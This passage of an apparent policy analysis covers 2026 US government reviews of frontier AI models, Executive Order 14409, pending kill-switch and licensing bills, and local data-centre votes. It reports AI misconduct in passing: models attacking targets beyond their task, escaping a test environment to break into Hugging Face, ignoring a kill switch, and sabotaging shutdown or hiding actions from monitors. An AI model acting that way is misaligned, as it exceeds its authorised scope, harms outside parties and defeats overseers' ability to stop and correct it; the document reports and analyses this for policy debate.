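Mythos also changed the government's position. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but it spent the spring drafting an order on early access to powerful models. An unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14.

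On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs officials to create classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government computers, decides whether a model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

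The order describes a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, strengthen their defences. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which might otherwise have to wait longer.

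The 30 days run only until the trusted partners receive the model, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, as section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws. These include export control, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

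### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used that power ten days later, just after Anthropic had launched two models. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was open to all users, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees.

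The directive was about foreigners, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans, to comply. This was presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

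The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Officials described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

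Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence sound weak, and the government may have had classified information that it did not share. But other researchers could test the comparison with GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right about it, the jailbreak alone did not justify suspending one company's models while leaving a rival's equally able model on sale. Anthropic also said that it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for weeks with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government therefore had a chance to raise its concerns before the launch, although the testing did not show that the model was safe.

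On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, nearly three weeks after the directive.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

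Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shared the trusted partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that officials knew who the partners were. But O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that the administration had to approve the customers, and Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, described approval customer by customer. If officials could reject customers, rather than only see a list of them, they shared OpenAI's choice of who could use its model.

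On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and a general release followed. The restriction had lasted only about two weeks. The government had not yet finished the framework meant to govern such reviews. OpenAI had no published procedure to follow, and neither the company nor its waiting customers could look up the requirements the model had to meet.

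### The framework that nobody outside could read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. According to details leaked to Axios and summarised in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. Closed models run in secure environments during the review, and developers' employees have only limited use of them for 30 days.

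This exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, because developers cannot recall open models. Officials may have reasoned that the strongest models were closed, or that a secret review works better with a few large companies than with thousands of volunteers. Neither reason would justify the exemption once an open-weight model had the abilities that alarmed them in Mythos.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the text of the rules. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says it also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was also calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured the big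 companies that had read the rules, because start-ups could not design models to meet a standard they had never seen.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview and five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished writing the rules for doing so. It cited a draft executive order from May as the record that covers its legal authority.

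The government had some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the tests could help attackers, or let developers train their models to pass. It also said that it derived the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. But it could keep the tests secret and still publish who judges the results, how long that takes and how to appeal. The seven-page procedure may well contain some sensitive sentences, but it is hard to believe that every part of it would endanger national security if published. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

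### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its next important decisions largely under its own framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks.

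Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, and said paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. OpenAI was thus trying to release most of the model widely while holding back the dangerous part.

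This only works if the safeguards hold. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, late September 2026) describes tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6. The public version has the filters, so these figures do not measure its danger. They still matter for the decision to release, because a filter designed to refuse dangerous requests may not stop a model that goes beyond a harmless request. OpenAI may have seen the results before the launch, but the public learned of them more than three weeks after it.

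The government's role in the launch is unclear. The withheld messages about trusted partners run until 17 September, so some may concern Astra, but the index does not name the models.

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that OpenAI then dropped its plan for an October launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to build better protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to the model's release, but other reports describe it as a delay to its training. Dario Amodei said that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

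### How deliberate the decisions were

The five main decisions met the conditions for a deliberate decision to very different degrees.

| Decision | Who decided | Evidence made public | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for partners only, April | Anthropic | Its own findings of software flaws | Company policy | No general release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, 12 June | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to all users | None from the government | Export-control powers; no published test for the models | Mythos 5 partly restored 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July |
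| GPT-5.6 limited preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None from the government | Order 14409, framework unfinished | Broad launch cleared by 8 July |
| GPT-6 Astra released with limits, 3 September | OpenAI; government's role unclear | Company's Critical rating | Company framework; government framework secret | Wide release, full cyber abilities for a few testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, late September | OpenAI | Press account of internal tests | Company framework | No October launch |

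Anthropic's April decision and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 best meet the conditions of timing and refusal, because each company held back a product it could have sold before the public had it. Anthropic's reasons were much easier to check than OpenAI's, since outsiders learned about the tests of GPT-6.1 mainly from a newspaper. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI seriously considered refusing to release Astra. OpenAI launched it less than four weeks after warning about a possible Critical rating, and judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, although it stood to profit from the release.

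The June directive came late, but it still worked because Fable 5 was a hosted model. Its clearest failing was that the government explained its reasons poorly. Anthropic could not correct a fault that the government had not properly described, and the public could not tell whether the danger justified cutting off a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The government reconsidered quickly, but a company in Anthropic's position had no set date for a review and no published standard to meet.

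The GPT-5.6 preview was better timed because the public did not yet have the model, and a short delay was much less disruptive than a recall. The preview's main weakness was that outsiders could not know what the government was looking for, or what it had found by the time it agreed to the broad launch.

None of these decisions was fully collective. An elected government has a better claim than a company to act for the public, but in June the government acted without a law written for such decisions. Graubünden's government also banned cars on its own authority, though it published its reasons and voters later had a chance to overturn the ban.

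### The charge of unpublished licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In its view, the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who may use them early and when they may be released to the public. The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion and objects that no specific statute limits this power, that the government need not publish its reasons, and that companies have no threshold to cite and no way to appeal.

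The Center and Cato both worry about favouritism. The Center imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Cato fears that a president could punish a company whose model gave answers he disliked, which would threaten free speech. Neither presents evidence that officials have used the framework in these ways, but the fear has some basis. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk. That label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology.

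The White House's official answer, stated in the order's disclaimer, is that the whole arrangement is voluntary. This is literally correct, because the order does not legally forbid deployment until a public authority gives permission, as licensing would. OpenAI broke no known law by planning an open launch, and the June directive stopped models that Anthropic had released without a licence.

The dispute is therefore about what would happen to a company that refused. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to take the request seriously. Cato adds that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the president's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Agreeing to a request backed by that possibility is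 not voluntary in the ordinary sense. But a company might also agree because it shares the concern or wants government contracts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the order existed, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 without any known official pressure.

The best test of government control would be a case in which a developer declined the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no reprisal. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether this has happened. For now, the evidence of control is strong for June and early July, when officials demonstrably affected who could use three models. It is weaker for the months after August, because outsiders cannot see how the finished framework works.

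The case for some kind of review is also strong. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system endangers people who have never used it, and its developer cannot repair the computers of a hospital or power company. Early access gives the owners of those systems time to fix the flaws. Rushed repairs are also dangerous. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, attributes a string of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies to software patches for flaws that AI had found.

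The Blaze objects that a pause gives China time to catch up. A review of up to 30 days would not lose much of a lead, particularly if the developer can keep working on its next model. The leaked limits on employees' use of a model under review would set the developer back further, since companies use their own models to write software.

The security case does not require a secret procedure, and even the critics accept much of it. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Democrats preparing to take control of Congress, however, complained that the administration had at times been too deferential to technology companies, according to the Wall Street Journal report.

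The government's practice could change without anyone outside noticing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who put the June order into effect, lost his post in November. The task force created in October has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. A second executive order on AI, signed on 29 September, mainly required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Publishing the framework would help, but a president can withdraw or rewrite an executive order, and Order 14409 states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Only Congress could give developers a lasting right to hear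 the government's reasons and challenge them.

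## Laws that would say who may stop a deployment

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models and began reviewing new ones without any law made for such decisions. Such a law could settle in advance whether a developer needs permission to release a model, who may stop a deployment, what they must prove and who may overrule them. The European Union has one. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), though several states have passed their own.

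### Permission first, as with drugs

Licensing is the strictest design short of a ban, and medicine has the most experience with it. An American drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the FDA how it plans to test the compound on people. The company may begin these trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects. They usually start with a few dozen people and end with several hundred or a few thousand. The company then submits the results, and the FDA typically takes eight months to a year to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company can therefore start trials if the FDA does nothing, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

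Once the FDA approves a drug, the company must report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, and the FDA can withdraw its approval after offering a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing later. Joseph Califano did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that had killed some of its users.

Two parts of this system would transfer easily to AI. The developer would have to produce the evidence, and a few testers would use a model before it was released to everyone. But the FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as lowering blood pressure, and checks whether it works. Nobody can list all the uses of a model that writes both poems and software, and its users can judge for themselves how well it does each task. A regulator would do better to leave that judgment to users and test for a short list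 of dangerous abilities.

Updates are a harder problem. A drug's formula stays the same for years, while developers may change a model every few weeks. If a developer finished a new version every two weeks and the regulator took 30 days to review each, customers would always be at least two versions behind, sometimes using versions with faults the developer had already fixed. American law on medical devices offers a partial answer. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without applying again. A licence for a model could likewise cover corrections and small improvements, but require a new review when the developer trained the model much further, gave it new tools or published its weights.

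A regulator can also license a hosted model on less evidence than it would require for a drug, because switching off a model is easier than recalling pills. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw than a drug, so permission before release is the only control that works.

The closest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit these models to the Energy Department for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. This is less than a licence, because developers would have to take part in the tests but their models would not have to pass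 them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) still welcomed the bill as a foundation for Congress to build on.

### What the laws in force allow

The EU AI Act does not require permission for a general-purpose model either. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission has been able to enforce these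 rules since 2 August 2026.

Unlike the American bills, the EU's law doesn't make intervention depend on a number of deaths. But the Commission can only remove a model from the European market, so a developer could go on using it in California. The duty to report incidents may reach further. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told both the public and the Commission's AI Office. The institute adds that recent assessments suggest US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

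California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow its own framework. This makes promises like those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly enforceable, but the state cannot order a model off the market.

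*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, because a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early or leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 is thus a response to the Collingridge dilemma, but it helps only if somebody uses the evidence before the technology is entrenched.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that prohibition and is closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

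### Who could halt a model under the American bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would license inspectors rather than models. A developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of that standard, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it.

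The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm from separate incidents is not added together. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

If such a risk is present or impending, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a provisional order that would require a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new evidence. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing,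 where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, but other officials might still be able to restrict one for different reasons, such as export control.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Its main requirement, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Lieu's office, is that developers of the most powerful systems stay technically able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This can be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch, so someone had to stop it by hand.

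The department could act when unintended conduct by an AI system had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it could also act before anyone was hurt, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitors. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, and might disable a single capability before suspending the whole system. Reuters' *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers* links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured tests and applies to systems that companies offer to outsiders, whereas the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

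Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on advanced AI would pause until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Tom's Hardware reports a proposed prison term of 20 years for developing superintelligence.

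The difficulty is that the ban's scope would depend on how strictly the new department read the definition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists three of the definition's criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models already show each ability to some degree, so the ban could cover products now on sale or only systems far beyond them.

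In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft. It uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

| Law or bill | Permission first? | Who may halt a model | On what threshold | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Yes | FDA or health secretary | Unsafe or ineffective; imminent hazard for immediate suspension | Hearing, then courts |
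| EU AI Act | No | European Commission | Non-compliance, or a serious and substantiated concern | EU courts |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Nobody | None | Courts, for fines |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security | 10 deaths, $100 million, or loss of control | Company can first petition the secretary |
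| Sanders–Casar bill | Banned outright | New AI department | Meets the definition of superintelligence | Courts |
| Anthropic draft | No | A federal judge | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | Higher courts |

### An imagined case under the Anthropic draft

Suppose the draft is law. On a Monday, an independent evaluator doing its regular review of a hosted model finds that the model can take over the control software of several water companies without human help. Criminals are already selling a way around the model's safeguards. The evaluator thinks an attack could seriously injure several hundred people.

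It first has to decide whether the law covers this kind of danger. Several hundred injuries are well above the threshold. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft covers only cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, so it would apply to a cyberattack but not to a wave of job losses. The danger must also be imminent. It might not be if the water companies could repair their software before anyone attacked, but people are trading ways around the safeguards, which suggests that the companies have little time.

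The evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. Even if the officials agree, they can't suspend the model themselves and have to take the evidence to the federal district court in Washington. If they need until the following Monday to prepare, and the judge hears both sides and orders a suspension on Wednesday, nine days will have passed since the discovery. If the chance of an attack was 1% a day, the risk over those nine days came to nearly 9%. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so a well-prepared department might need only a day or two.

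The developer could switch the model off on the first Monday, as companies have done with other models. The court matters when the developer disagrees with the evaluator or fears losing customers to a rival. If the judge is unsure, the model stays available.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could sign a provisional order as soon as the verifier's report arrived, and explain it at a hearing afterwards. This protects the water companies' customers better, but it leaves the developer less protected, because a mistaken order could keep a harmless model off the market for up to 45 days unless the hearing ended it sooner. That is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June and July. A short provisional order still seems better if the hearing is quick, because officials can restore a hosted model in a day but can't undo the injuries.

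Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable after June, but it also serves the company's interests. If Anthropic described the evidence against Fable 5 correctly, its draft would probably have protected the company from the order it received.

### Objections to these powers

Some critics think the thresholds are too high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* relays this complaint about Anthropic's draft, and the FRONTIER Act has the same numbers. But a high threshold protects companies from officials who want to punish them for other reasons, which is what Cato fears. The stronger complaint is about the word "imminent". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Officials could then order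 modest repairs on modest evidence and reserve suspension for emergencies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists automated AI research as a fourth risk that could amplify the other three, but Anthropic's draft does not make it a ground for suspension.

Economists have long worried about capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that regulates it. Large companies can pay lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't afford, and Anthropic is drafting a law that it is also asking to be bound by. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by requiring outside verifiers only for the very largest developers. But the bill lets officials raise, and not lower, the threshold of computing power at which it applies. Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold,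 and only Congress could then bring it back under the law.

Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds this at odds with the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That statement was conditional. So was another, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, which opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The company told Bloomberg that the draft represents that framework (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

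An order against a model may also conflict with free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's licensing of films and held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft fits that requirement well. The FRONTIER Act fits it less well, because the secretary could act before a judge had seen the evidence.

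Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An order against an open-weight release would probably be harder to defend than one against a hosted service, because releasing weights is more like publishing. Courts have sometimes allowed orders against publication when the danger was grave enough. In 1979 a judge blocked the *Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped its case.

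In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, says a mandatory kill switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. He also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. Both risks are real, but a company that can already switch off its model loses little by being required to keep that ability, and the bill doesn't prevent it from doing more than the standard requires.

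The worry about speed applies more to the routine parts of the FRONTIER Act. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first frameworks would be due in January 2028. Fathom replies that licensed verifiers can improve their tests as the technology changes, without waiting for a new rule.

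The verifiers may be too lenient, since the companies pay them. Anthropic's draft would allow direct payment as long as the amount did not depend on the result. That is a weak protection, because a verifier who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. Anthropic's earlier framework had a better remedy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating and assigning verifiers, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

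Good evidence supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because judging a model is much harder than checking a chimney, but the temptation to report falsely is the same. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding, though each developer would still choose its own verifier.

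Employees may notice a danger before any evaluator does. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would let them report it to the government but, unlike the longer draft it grew out of, would not protect them from losing their jobs.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these bills. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and he gained influence in November when House Democrats elected him caucus chair.

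The FRONTIER Act was referred first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and then to the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November. The original would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, but the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

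The Sanders–Casar bill is before both houses, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill against models that can improve themselves. Anthropic has not said how widely it has circulated its draft or how lawmakers received it. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

Any bill that does not pass by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control. After the midterm elections, they will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, which seems possible given how many Republicans have sponsored AI bills. If President Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override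 him, even if every Democrat votes with them.

Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, thinks kill switches, incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract enough votes to override a veto. Congress could also attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to refuse. Wiblin doubts that the same is true of rules strong enough to slow AI development.

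## Public votes and citizens' assemblies

In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided what AI companies could build near them, while Congress had left its AI bills unfinished. A referendum can bind a government directly. People can also elect officials, leave a question to a small group of citizens who study it, or answer a company's request for advice, but these methods leave more of the final decision to others.

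### Austria's vote on a finished power station

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on a law that would have let the country's first nuclear power station start up. Electricity companies had begun building it at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972, and the finished plant had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or 1.4 billion euros in today's money. Voters rejected the law by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709 (50.47% to 49.53%), and the plant never operated. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and attempts to reverse the ban faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

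By Collingridge's reasoning, this vote came very late because the money was already spent. But no home or factory depended on the plant yet, so Austrians could refuse it without changing how they lived. The electricity industry also built a coal-fired station nearby as a substitute, though it had harms of its own.

The voters' reasons are harder to establish than the result. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people who had nothing against nuclear power probably voted No to get rid of him. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so they may have decided the outcome. Kreisky stayed in office and won the election the following year.

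### The data-centre measures of November 2026

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten US states on 3 November. Voters took the restrictive side in 40, passing 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 proposals in favour of data centres.

| Measure | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
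| Ban on all data centres | Approved | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large ones | Approved | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | Approved | 5 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 |
| Non-binding statement of support | Defeated | 7 |
| Permission to build on particular land | Defeated | 5 |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Defeated | 1 |

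Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that voters banned data centres or halted all planned ones everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. This overstates the result, because nine of the 40 measures had no legal force. Harwood's voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

Many of the limits apply only to very large data centres. Trenton, Ohio, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, thresholds of about that size allow what people consider a normal data centre but block the giant campuses, though critics doubt that the thresholds have a clear technical basis. State law often protects projects that already have approval. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that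 permitted projects in the state will largely go ahead.

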